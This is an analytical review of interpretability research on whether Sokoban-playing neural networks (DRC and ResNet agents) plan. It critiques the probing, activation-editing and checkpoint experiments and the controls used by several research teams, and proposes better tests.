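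The conclusion fits the other results. If the memory is a map with arrows on it, finding the action five steps ahead means following the arrows from the agent's position, which a weighted sum cannot do. The comparison is uneven, though, because each position gives the one-square probe 64 training examples, one per square, and the whole-board probe only one. That is about 43,000 examples per weight for the one-square probe and 10 for the whole-board probe, so some of the whole-board probe's failure may come from too little data. The experiment is evidence against a list of actions that is easy to read linearly, and weaker evidence against a list stored in some other form.

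The team also tested close variants of its two chosen facts, such as the side from which the agent will next leave a square. Probes could decode these too, but with somewhat lower scores, so the original pair fits the agent's memory modestly better than the variants do.

Researchers who try enough definitions of what to probe for will find one that works on a given network, perhaps only by luck. When the team trained another DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, they could decode little with probes for agent moves. "After experimentation", they could decode a version limited to the next 16 steps. They reported both attempts and rightly called the results very preliminary. Choosing the definition on one network and testing it on another guards against lucky results, but this again takes more than one training run.

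### How the plans change during a level

When Bush and colleagues applied the box probe to every square, they got a map of arrows, which they call the agent's internal plan. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they show, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and sometimes change after running into an obstacle. They take this as a sign of search from both ends. They designed the levels to make these plans easy to see, and they present five examples of each pattern without counting how often each occurs.

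Two sets of examples bear on whether the agent evaluates its plans. In the first, the team added a wall during the level that blocked the planned route, and the agent found another route in all five examples. In the second, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three examples and kept to the old one in two. The team conjectures that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. A network that repairs broken routes but never compares the lengths of working ones would also miss shortcuts, although this makes it harder to explain why the agent took three of them. The examples were few and chosen by hand, so they don't clearly favor either explanation.

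The team also measured how the plan improves with time. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and scored the probes' predictions on 1,000 levels after each pass. Macro F1 rose steadily. They did not compare this result with anything. Any recurrent network given a new board might hold more useful information after its fifteenth pass than after its first, whether it is searching or applying rules whose effects take time to spread.

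A more telling experiment varied only the length of a corridor. The team designed levels with a box and a target at the corridor's far end and another box next to a target at its entrance. Pushing the second box onto that target, the obvious first move, sealed the corridor and made the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. Each extra step therefore let the agent handle a corridor about four squares longer.

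The shortest corridor is a control for the longer ones, because little differs except the distance. The result rules out heuristics that respond to the whole board at once, since distance would not affect them. A rule that passes a signal along the corridor, square by square, until it reaches the entrance would show the same pattern. The plans the team decoded during the thinking steps look very much like this, with a path growing backward from the far box and the first move changing when the path reaches the entrance. Whether to call that search depends on whether the network weighs the two first moves against each other, which the corridor test doesn't measure.

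### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. The probe has a weight vector for each label, and adding the vector for "right" to a square's memory makes the probe more likely to output "right" there. If the network uses its memory in the same way, the agent's behaviour should change to match the edited plan.

The two types of test level each offer a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In "agent route" levels, the agent itself has to reach a region of the board. In "box route" levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. At each step, the edit added the "never" vector to every square of the short route. It also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had followed it. The control used vectors from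 five randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same length as the learned ones.

The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five probes, with standard deviations.

| Layer edited | Agent route, learned vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, learned vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
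| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The learned vectors win in all six comparisons, and this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the agent uses what the probes find. The control is nonetheless much less clean than the averages suggest. For five scores that lie between 0 and some maximum M, with mean m and variance s²,

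M ≥ m + s²/m

For the agent route at layer 3, the published deviations imply that the best of the five random probes succeeded in at least about 79% of levels, or 69% if those are sample deviations, which divide by four instead of five. At least one random probe therefore sent the agent the long way round in most levels, while others must have had almost no effect.

Random vectors probably succeed by disturbing the squares of the short route so much that the agent avoids them, leaving only the long route. A further experiment by the team supports this explanation. When they edited only the long route, the success rate fell, much more for the agent route than for the box route. They conclude that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". On this view, much of the agent-route result shows only that the agent detours around squares the edit has made unattractive,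 not that it carries out an edited plan.

The evidence is most convincing for the box route at layer 3, where the learned vectors succeeded 81% of the time and the random ones 4%. Disturbance alone hardly ever makes the agent push a box the long way and still finish the level. The one-square probes read box pushes better at layer 2 (0.93) than at layer 3 (0.87), but edits work better at layer 3. How easily a probe can read a fact from a layer is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the network relies on it there.

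Two features of the experiment limit the precision of the table. First, the 200 levels of each type are 25 designs, each rotated and reflected into eight orientations. If the agent treats all eight alike, there are only 25 independent cases, and the standard error on a success rate of 80% is 8 points instead of 3. Second, the experiment used only five random probes. The five learned probes are nearly identical, so the test in effect compares one learned vector with five random ones, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Testing 20 or more random vectors would have taken little compute, since it only requires replaying the levels.

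One entry gives a mean success rate of 98.8% with zero deviation across five probes, each tested on 200 levels. These figures can't all be right, because a success rate on 200 levels must be a multiple of 0.5%, and so must the mean of five identical rates. Either the zero deviation or the number of levels is probably a misprint, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A stricter control would add learned vectors with the wrong meaning, such as "left" where the long route needs "up". Such an edit has the right size and lies in a direction that the network uses. If it failed where the correct vector succeeded, the difference would have to come from the vector's meaning.

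The team's other edits were meant to make the agent play better. They were tested on 200 further levels with a corridor trap, of which the agent solves none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. One kind of edit added a vector for the push that moves the entrance box out of the way. Its success shows little more than that the vector can steer the next push, because the edit itself specifies the correct push. Another kind marked the agent as about to step into the corridor and left the box alone. This edit works only if the network uses its own planned move to change what it does with a box, which is closer to planning. It was highly successful at layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random vectors, but at layer 3 the box edit worked much better. The team suggests that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. That is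 plausible for this agent, but another training run might divide the work among the layers differently.

All of these levels are handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed a more precise edit to get any effect on the ordinary hard levels.

### Checkpoints from one training run

The last comparison is between the agent and earlier versions of itself. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they measured the macro F1 of freshly trained probes and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from the extra steps only once the probes could decode its future moves well. They take this as a sign that the agent uses those representations to plan.

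An early checkpoint is in some ways an attractive negative control, since it has the same architecture and comes from the same run but doesn't yet benefit from thinking. The trouble is that nearly everything about an agent improves during early training, and any two things that improve will correlate. Suppose that two scores each rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the checkpoints, with independent random fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance from the steady rise is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the expected correlation is

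0.083 / (0.083 + 0.010) = 0.89

The scores need have nothing in common except that training improves both.

Part of the rise in the probes' F1 scores may come from the agent's behaviour becoming more orderly, whether or not it represents its plans any better. At each checkpoint, the probes predict what that version of the agent will do, and an agent that goes straight to the boxes and pushes them to targets is easier to predict than one that wanders.

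In an appendix, the team made a more specific comparison, plotting the improvement in the probes' F1 between the first and fifteenth passes of thinking time against the number of extra levels solved. A link between these quantities is more interesting because both measure the benefit of the same extra computation. But both also grow over the same 50 million steps, which could by itself make them correlate.

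Measuring a third quantity would help distinguish a real connection from a shared trend. If the share of ordinary levels solved, or a probe's score for a fact unrelated to planning, tracked the thinking-time gain just as closely, the correlation would not be evidence about plans in particular. One could also compare the changes from one checkpoint to the next, which removes the steady rise, or train several agents and check whether those whose probe scores rise later also begin to benefit later from extra thinking time.

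Probe scores and the gain from extra thinking time may diverge later in training, which would provide another test. The probes on the finished agent scored somewhat higher than those at 50 million steps, so the representations kept improving, but the thinking-time gain may not have. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it declined on medium levels as training went on, and *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* reports that it fades on easier levels. Probe scores can also fall, as in the transformer study with ten copies, where accuracy near the output layer dropped after 100,000 training steps. If probe scores kept rising while the gain on medium levels shrank, the simple account that better plans produce a larger benefit from thinking would need changing. One possible change is that an agent with good plans from the start of a level has less left to gain. Bush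 and colleagues' checkpoints stop too early to show whether this happens, but a longer run such as FAR.AI's would cover the later training.

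## A feed-forward network as a control that passed the test

An early checkpoint makes a poor negative control because it also plays badly. A ResNet avoids that problem, since it solves nearly as many ordinary levels as DRC. It also has no memory, so it can't develop a plan over several moves. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues each trained probes on a ResNet as well as on DRC, and the probes found future moves in both ResNets. If they had found none, the ResNets would have been strong Sokoban players that failed the test, and DRC's pass would have been stronger evidence of planning.

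### Plans in two ResNets

Bush and colleagues' ResNet has 24 blocks, each with two convolutions. A convolution recomputes the numbers stored for each square from those of nearby squares, and the network runs all its blocks once per move. The team trained one such network for 250 million steps, using the same training scheme as for their DRC, and fitted probes after every block. Probe scores for box pushes rose until about block 10 and those for agent moves until about block 16. Both then fell, which is unsurprising for a network that only has to output the next move. The team hypothesizes that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then what that means for the agent's movements.

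They also mapped the decoded box plan through the first ten blocks at the start of four levels. By block 10, the plan was a working solution in two of the four. In one level, the plan first sent both left-hand boxes to the same target, then a few blocks later sent one of them to a different target. They see a resemblance to DRC's search from both ends and call the whole ResNet study "preliminary evidence".

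The team then edited the ResNet's activations in the levels with a short and a long route, multiplying the probe vectors by 4. The edits worked very well at the first block in both types of level, although probes were more accurate at later blocks. The team attributes this to the agent forming its initial plan in the lowest layer and refining it afterwards, which makes the earliest version the easiest to change.

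This explanation has a problem, because information can't travel far in the first block. If the ResNet's filters cover 3×3 squares, as DRC's do, the block's two convolutions carry information only two squares. The activations for a square after the first block therefore depend on little more than the 5×5 window around it. They can't yet encode a route across the board, and can encode at most a local guess, such as that a box beside a target will go onto it.

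Editing the first block is also almost like editing the board. Another 23 blocks compute with the changed values, so marking the short route "never" may have much the same effect as building a wall across it, and any competent player would then go round, whether or not it plans. An edit at a late block leaves few blocks to respond to it. This would explain why edits worked best where probes were weaker, without assuming that the first block holds a plan. One could test this explanation by adding the vector that the network uses for walls instead of the probe's "never" vector. If both had the same effect, the first-block result would show only that the ResNet responds to its input.

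FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks with 27 convolutions in total. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all the blocks at once, using levels from the medium set, and it predicted the direction of future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%. Their DRC(3,3) probe scored 86.4%. The two figures are close, but the tests behind them differed in several ways:

- The DRC probe was tested on the hard levels, and the team left out the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming.
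- The ResNet probe read 1,024 numbers per square, and the DRC probe read 192.
- A probe on a single ResNet block reached at most 63.9%.

The team suggests that a probe on all the blocks does so much better because different blocks compute different parts of the plan. A probe with 1,024 inputs may also be able to assemble the answer from many weak cues that the network itself never combines. The team doesn't report results for the same probe trained on all the blocks of an untrained ResNet, which would show how much of the jump from 63.9% to 84.5% comes from the number of inputs.

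Their introduction describes the ResNet's plan representation as causal, but the appendix on the ResNet reports only probes, not edits. The causal evidence for ResNets therefore comes from the one network that Bush and colleagues edited.

### Does the ResNet plan, or is the test too easy?

These results may mean that the ResNet also plans, within a single pass through its blocks. Planning does not by definition require memory between moves, and depth can take its place. The 48 convolutions in Bush and colleagues' network can carry a signal at least 48 squares, and a corridor that snakes back and forth across an 8×8 board is about 35 squares long. DRC(3,3) applies nine recurrent layers per move, so the ResNet has more successive steps for each decision.

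Other experiments support the idea that depth and memory can serve the same purpose. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents in pairs, one that carried its state from one move to the next and one that did not, with about the same amount of computation per move. The agents with memory reached their best scores with two to four layers. Under the largest budget, the agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, though they always scored lower. They also applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two agents with memory. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at the start of a level, and the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves.

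In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies one block repeatedly to the current board until its choice of move settles. Their probes predicted the pushes in an optimal solution, and these pushes became easier to decode with each loop. Those pushes are a better label than the agent's own future moves because they don't depend on how predictable the agent is.

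The other interpretation is that a plan can be decoded even from a network that doesn't plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a paper about language models, describes a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though the task requires no planning. A good Sokoban player's pushes are similarly constrained, because each box has few sensible routes and most wrong moves lose. Heuristics computed in stages, from local cues to distant ones, would also become easier to decode from block to block.

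Both interpretations could be true, since the ResNet might plan and the test might still pass networks that don't. The ResNet's pass therefore changes the case for DRC very little. Take the earlier assumptions, a 90% pass rate for planners and an unknown one for non-planners, and give each network independently a 50% chance of being a planner. If both networks pass, the chance that DRC plans is

(0.81 + 0.45) / (0.81 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.33) = 0.62

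The four terms in the denominator cover the cases where both networks plan, only DRC plans, only the ResNet plans, and neither plans. DRC's pass alone gave a 64% probability that it plans, and a pass by a network known not to plan would have lowered that to 57%. A control that might itself plan is much less informative than one that definitely doesn't.

### Experiments that could decide it

A more demanding edit in Sokoban would mark the last push of a route and test whether the first moves change to lead there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a similar condition for language models. It requires the representation of a future word to cause the model to output that word, and also to write a context in which the word fits. Bush and colleagues marked only the first square of the long route and blocked the short one, so their edits mostly test the first of these conditions. If marking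 the last push changed the first moves, the ResNet would be using the end of its plan to choose its next move. Predictions that the network doesn't use wouldn't have this effect.

Researchers could also trace the computation. In their later study of DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues found filters that extend a route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. These filters encode how each action changes position, so they are part of a learned model of the game. Obstacles add negative values to the route, and the same filters carry those values back along it, deleting the last few steps so that another route can grow. Finding the same parts in a ResNet would be strong evidence that it plans in a similar way. If researchers instead found detectors for common arrangements of boxes and walls, the decoded plan would look more like a by-product of good heuristics.

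The corridor experiment from the DRC study could also be run on ResNets of different depths. A network that works out a route square by square should fail once the corridor is too long for its depth, and the longest corridor it can solve should grow steadily as blocks are added. As in the DRC study, this result would be evidence against whole-board heuristics but not against a rule that passes a signal along the corridor.

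### Networks between the two extremes

Both teams also probed DRCs of other shapes. The table lists all the networks and each one's gain on medium levels from five thinking steps (six for DRC(3,3)).

| Network | Layers applied per move | Gain from thinking steps | Probes find future pushes | Edits change the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 4.7% | yes | yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 5.3% | yes, in layers 6 to 8 | yes |
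| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 0.8% | yes | yes, box routes less often |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | yes | yes, less well far ahead | not reported |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | 48 | impossible | yes, best near block 10 | yes, best at block 1 |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | 27 | impossible | yes | not reported |

The probes found future pushes in every trained Sokoban player. Nobody has yet shown a network that plays well but fails this test.

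The most useful comparison is between DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), which Bush and colleagues both trained for 100 million steps. Both apply nine layers per move, so five thinking steps give each network 45 extra layer applications. With these extra applications, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more medium levels, and DRC(1,9) only 0.8% more.

If the team used its usual 1,000 medium levels, DRC(1,9)'s 0.8% improvement is a net gain of eight levels. Thinking steps turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so a net gain of eight is distinguishable from chance only if no more than about a dozen levels changed outcome. DRC(9,1)'s net gain of 53 would be distinguishable from chance even if 700 levels had changed outcome. The thinking-time test therefore clearly detects an effect in DRC(9,1), but it may not detect one in DRC(1,9).

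Yet the plan that probes decode from DRC(1,9) does improve during those 45 extra passes, and edits can steer the network. If DRC(1,9) plans, the thinking-time test nearly gave a false negative, and if it doesn't, the probes and edits gave a false positive. Planning may also come in degrees, and DRC(1,9) may do a little of it. It solves 84.9% of ordinary levels, against 94.2% for DRC(9,1), and a weak planner might extend its plan without avoiding more fatal mistakes.

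DRC(9,1) is another example showing that the layer where probes are most accurate isn't always the layer that controls behaviour. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate at layer 8, but edits to the box route worked much better at layer 6. The team thinks the network represents its box plan in several layers and changes it in only one.

Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1) had a box-probe F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted the next few pushes well and distant ones less well. Extra thinking steps removed about 60% of the network's early loops, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). We would expect DRC(1,1) to rank below DRC(3,3) if it plans less well, but it is also the weaker player, and a probe that only tracked good play would produce the same ranking.

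Whether DRC(1,1) or the ResNet appears to have the clearer plan depends on how much of the ResNet the probe reads. The ResNet scores 84.5% when the probe reads all its blocks, against 72.3% for DRC(1,1), but only 63.9% when the probe reads its best single block.

### What the ResNet can still control for

The ResNet works as a control for measurements that depend on memory. FAR.AI found that DRC's decoded plan gets longer and more accurate over its first moves, but the ResNet's does not. As boxes reach their targets, fewer pushes remain to predict, so a probe might score better later in a level whatever the network does. The ResNet's lack of improvement is evidence against that explanation.

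The ResNet is a much weaker control for thinking steps. A network without memory cannot gain anything from them, whether or not it plans, so testing the ResNet could reveal only a bug in the experiment, such as a time limit that changed along with the thinking steps. The ResNet is a similarly weak control for pacing, because a memoryless agent that walked in a loop would return to the same board with nothing gained. If it always picked its top-rated move, it would then repeat the loop forever.

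The ResNet can't serve as a negative control for probes and edits until someone establishes that it doesn't plan. Its results are evidence against a different claim, that learned plans need a recurrent network.

A better control would be too limited to plan but still able to play. Guez and colleagues already had such a network, a DRC(1,1) whose memory was wiped at every step, which they used to select the medium levels. It applies a single recurrent layer per move and can't continue a computation from the previous move, so it can do almost no step-by-step route planning. Neither team reports probing it. It wouldn't be a perfect negative control, because its last layers process the whole board at once and could detect some distant dangers directly, but it could still show how high a probe scores on a player with very little opportunity to plan.

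### Agents that plan by design, and agents that only seem to

Positive controls are easier to find, because some agents plan by construction. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared four kinds of Sokoban agent. MuZero runs a tree search in a learned model of the game, and Thinker learns how to use such a model. They classed DRC as an "implicit" planner and a feed-forward convolutional network, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, as non-planning. They trained three agents of each kind for 25 million steps. A separate network predicted each agent's next five moves from the board and the current move, with or without the agent's internal state. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

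Access to MuZero's plans raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans gave a similar gain. The internal states of DRC and of the feed-forward network each gave a moderate gain. Chung and colleagues suggest that these states may contain plans, or may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. They leave the question open and note that answering it would require working out how the networks compute.

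The test can therefore detect a plan that is there to read. The MuZero result is a limited positive control for probing, though, because the predictor received MuZero's most-visited line of play, written out as boards, moves and rewards. A plan spread over a network's activations is much harder to read. A network like VIN, which stores its position values in a known place, would be a closer match. If a linear probe couldn't recover the coming moves from such a network, its failure on another network would be little evidence that the other network had no plan.

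The negative control has a different problem, which is that its "non-planning" label is uncertain. The team chose the label partly because such agents usually play badly in domains that need planning. But 25 million steps is early in training, and Guez and colleagues' ResNet was still far from its final score at about that point. Chung and Krueger were also among the researchers who later reported preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet trained with IMPALA, so the same kind of network has been used both as an example of an agent that doesn't plan and as a candidate planner.

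In another experiment, they ran the DRC and feed-forward agents for five moves in an accurate learned model of the game and gave the predictor the result. With this simulation, it predicted both agents' moves better than it had predicted MuZero's and Thinker's from their plans. An agent's future moves follow from the board and its policy, so high accuracy alone isn't evidence that the agent represents them in advance.

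Psychologists have met the same problem in the two-step task, a common laboratory test of whether people and animals plan. On each trial the subject chooses action A or B. Each action usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other one, and the stages differ in how often they give a reward. If a subject chooses A, lands in B's usual stage and gets a reward, a planner should switch to B next time, while a subject that repeats whatever was rewarded should stay with A. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) ran simulated agents through a simplified version of the task. One agent learned a fixed rule for each outcome, such as "after a reward in B's stage, choose B", and so switched as a planner would. An analysis covering several past trials distinguished it from a planner, because only the latest trial affected its choices. A second agent estimated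 which stage was currently giving more rewards and chose by a fixed rule from that estimate. It passed this analysis too, and earned about as much reward as the planner. The researchers could distinguish it from the planner only by fitting a model of each strategy to the choices and comparing the fits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* later changed the task so that the usual destinations of the two actions sometimes swapped, which stops such fixed rules from working.

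Neither Sokoban team built a non-planning network designed to pass its tests. A team could write a rule-based player that pushes the nearest box toward the nearest free target, train a network to copy it, and run the same probes and edits on the copy. This player would fail many levels, but its pushes would be very predictable. If probes decoded the copy's routes as well as they decode DRC's, their success on DRC would be weak evidence of planning.

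Researchers can also use a network as its own control by testing it where it has no reason to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this for language models, which produce text in small units called tokens. In every layer of three models, its probes predicted the token eight places ahead in ordinary text no better than a guess based on how common each token is. This makes it more likely that a probe's success at predicting a coming rhyme reflects something specific to rhyming. For Sokoban, one could train a DRC only on levels where the obvious push is always safe, then probe it in the usual way. High scores there would mean that the probes respond to orderly play.

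Training can also remove the incentive to prepare for later steps. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) studies "myopic" models, in which the computation at each position is trained only to help predict the next token. A DRC could be trained similarly, by blocking the learning signal from later moves so that it doesn't change what the network stores in memory now. Comparing this DRC with an ordinary one would show how much of the decoded plan exists because it helps with later moves. The myopic DRC could still plan within the nine layers it applies before each move, just as the ResNet may within its blocks.

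## Where two analyses of the Sokoban agents disagree

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a DRC(3,3), fitted probes to it and edited its memory. Both teams could decode where the agent would push boxes and change its play by editing what they had decoded. But they got very different results when they edited the agent's own route, and drew different conclusions about whether the network searches.

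### How separate the two teams were

The two networks came from separate training runs with different inputs and very different lengths of training, but the papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI. He is also an author of the later paper that analyzed how FAR.AI's network works internally. Both networks trained on the same 900,000 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the layout of their probes, and some of the facts they probed for, from Bush and colleagues.

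The agreement is therefore good evidence that future box pushes are decodable in more than one training run. It is weaker evidence that an outside team would have described the network the same way, because the two teams shared their ideas about what to look for. Du and Chung's AI agents, which designed their own analyses, come closest to an outside check.

### Why the same kind of edit worked 7% or 99% of the time

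Taufeeque and colleagues sampled moments from the hard benchmark levels and edited the network's memory at the current square of the box or the agent, to make that box or agent move in a direction the network had not chosen. They then checked whether the agent acted accordingly. Edits with the box-direction probe worked 49.3% of the time, and edits with the agent-direction probe 7.1%. Two further probes, for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next, had even less effect (5.5% and 4.6%). The next-box probe had a slightly higher F1 than the agent-direction probe (74% against 72%), so here again, information that a probe could read from the network was of little use for changing its behaviour.

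Bush and colleagues got their agent to take the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. The two tests differed in almost every way.

| | Handmade levels (Bush) | Hard levels (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 25 designs of each type, in eight orientations | benchmark levels that defeat greedy play |
| Squares edited | the whole short route and the start of the long one | the current square of the box or agent |
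| Success | the agent solves the level by the long route | the agent acts as the edit intended |
| Random edits for comparison | yes | none reported |
| Agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 7.1% |
| Box route | 56% to 81% | 49.3% |

The box results are fairly close, so the main disagreement to explain is over the agent's route. Part of the explanation is probably whether the agent was pushing a box. In Bush's levels for the agent's route, all the boxes are in another part of the board, so the agent is only walking. FAR.AI's later study found that the channels storing the agent's own path affect its behaviour only when it is not pushing a box. FAR.AI had not filtered for this condition in its tests. On a hard level, an edit to the agent's path that lands in the middle of a push may therefore have no effect.

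A detour also does less harm on Bush's levels, where both routes lead to a solution and an agent sent the long way loses only a few steps. On a hard level, the wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their box edits seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to an obvious dead end.

One of FAR.AI's own handmade levels supports this reading. It had a single box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent, and an edit with the agent-direction probe made the agent consistently take the path the researchers had chosen. One level is very little evidence, but it suggests that the two networks respond similarly to such edits and that the tests account for most of the gap.

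The editing methods differ too. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector w to the stored numbers g for a square:

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that direction by the same amount, ‖w‖², whatever the score was before. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that lifts the score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the stored state and p the probe's vector. They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. This edit is more precise, but it covers only one square, and they suspect that the unedited squares still hold contradictory information. When they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. Bush and colleagues kept editing the whole short route throughout the level, so their network had less chance to recover.

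The 24,000 data points behind FAR.AI's averages probably overstate the evidence for the box result. The reported 95% interval is ±2.0 points, which fits about 2,400 independent edits, whereas 24,000 would give about ±0.6. The interval for the agent-direction probe does fit 24,000, so the box test may have had fewer usable moments because the agent moves more often than the boxes do. Even 2,400 edits on ordinary hard levels cover far more variety than 25 designs.

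### The best-of-three score

A good agent should avoid a push that ruins the puzzle, so Taufeeque and colleagues also report a "best-case" score. It counts a moment as a success if an edit toward any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end. The box edits scored 82.5% and the agent edits 20.7%.

Three tries will succeed more often than one, whatever the edit does. If each try works with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

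1 − (1 − c)³

Substituting the average scores of 49.3% and 7.1% gives 87% and 20%. The reported best-case scores are close to these, so they add little to the averages and don't establish that the failed edits were cases of the agent refusing bad pushes. A direct test would be to sort the directions into safe and bad ones beforehand and report the success rate on the safe ones.

The score also needs a chance level, measured by scoring random edits with the same rule. An edit that only randomized the agent's next move would produce a given direction 25% of the time, but would pass the best-of-three test 58% of the time. The chance level hardly matters for the box probe, because random edits would have to make the agent push a box in the requested direction 44% of the time to reach 82.5%, which is very unlikely. It matters much more for the agent-direction score of 20.7%, because a chance rate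 of 7.4% per direction would be enough to produce it.

### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues concluded from the way routes grew in their examples that their agent had learned something that strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". In other examples, they removed the agent from the board, and the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although it later dropped them on some of these boards. It also drew routes on boards with five or six boxes. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network searches for ways to connect boxes to targets, but a learned habit of drawing lines between them might produce the same results.

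Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with "low confidence", that their DRC(3,3) does not search in their strict sense. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held two at once or compared their values.

Their main attempt to find such values used the network's own estimate of its future reward. A probe that read a layer's whole memory explained 98% to 99.7% of the variance in this estimate, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41% to 79%. The team looked for the values of competing plans in maps of the one-square readings and saw none. They think the whole-memory probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that nearly determines the reward.

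This is weak evidence against search. The values might take a form the probe can't read. The box-direction probe also outputs only one direction per square, so it can't show two competing pushes of the same box from the same place. Finally, the team trained its probes without the first five moves of every level, and if the network compares plans at all, it probably does so during those moves.

### Path channels

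FAR.AI then turned from probes to the weights of the same network. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined its 96 channels, where a channel is one of the numbers that the network stores for every square. They labelled 59 of them "path channels". Each of the simplest ones stands for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that cross the same square at different times.

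The filters that connect these channels extend routes from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from their arrows. Filters that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when the straight line stops. Because the same filters run on every square at once, many routes grow in parallel. Bush and colleagues' description of how plans form was therefore confirmed in a different network with a different method.

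Analysis of the weights also revealed the competition between routes that the probes had missed. On a level built to have two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the channels on the network's first pass. Channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, and the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the filters between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

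They also tested backtracking, the use of negative values to erase a blocked route. They changed the negative value on one square to a positive one and checked whether the neighbouring square on the route kept its activation. It did in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions, and say that filtering out those cases would raise it.

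The channels thus hold several candidate routes, discard some and keep one. Whether this is search in FAR.AI's sense depends on how the network chooses which route to keep. In the most informative experiment, the network started with two partly filled-in routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

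So in these cases the network chose the route that connected first, or most strongly, and length did not matter in itself. The network normally picks short routes because they take fewer passes to complete. The agent's usual preference for the short route in Bush's levels is therefore not evidence that it compares lengths. This may also explain why the agent sometimes ignored a shortcut that opened later, since a finished route would already have suppressed other routes.

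I think the two teams disagree mostly about what counts as search. The network generates alternatives and rejects those that run into obstacles, which satisfies a loose definition. FAR.AI's stricter definition requires choosing based on predicted outcomes, and the head-start experiment is evidence against the network doing that, at least for the length of a route. The experiment used a single artificial level and didn't test whether the network compares two workable plans for all four boxes, where one would block a target.

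### Controls in the path-channels study

The best-controlled experiment tested where the network keeps its long-term information. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one group of channels with the values they would hold if the network had just started and had seen only the previous board. This cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37.

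The path channels might matter more simply because there are more of them, so the team also reset a random 37 of them. The drop was 41.3%, about four times the drop from resetting 37 other channels. Group size therefore doesn't explain the difference, though how strongly the two groups are active still might. The result is also consistent with a network that builds its routes by heuristics, since it would need to store them too.

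Other comparisons are less convincing. The team checked its labels by predicting each channel's values from the current board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 66% for channels labelled as box movement and 48% for channels that combine several directions, but unlabelled channels reached 40%. Predictions from the board alone stayed below 20% "for all channels", which is odd because some channels mainly mark the targets, and the board shows where those are. The figure may have been meant only for the path channels.

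In the editing tests, changing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the earlier probe, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not a clear improvement. For the agent's own movement, the score rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, which suggests that the old probe was a poor tool for editing movement. But these are again best-of-three scores with no random edit for comparison, and scrambling alone could reach 58%.

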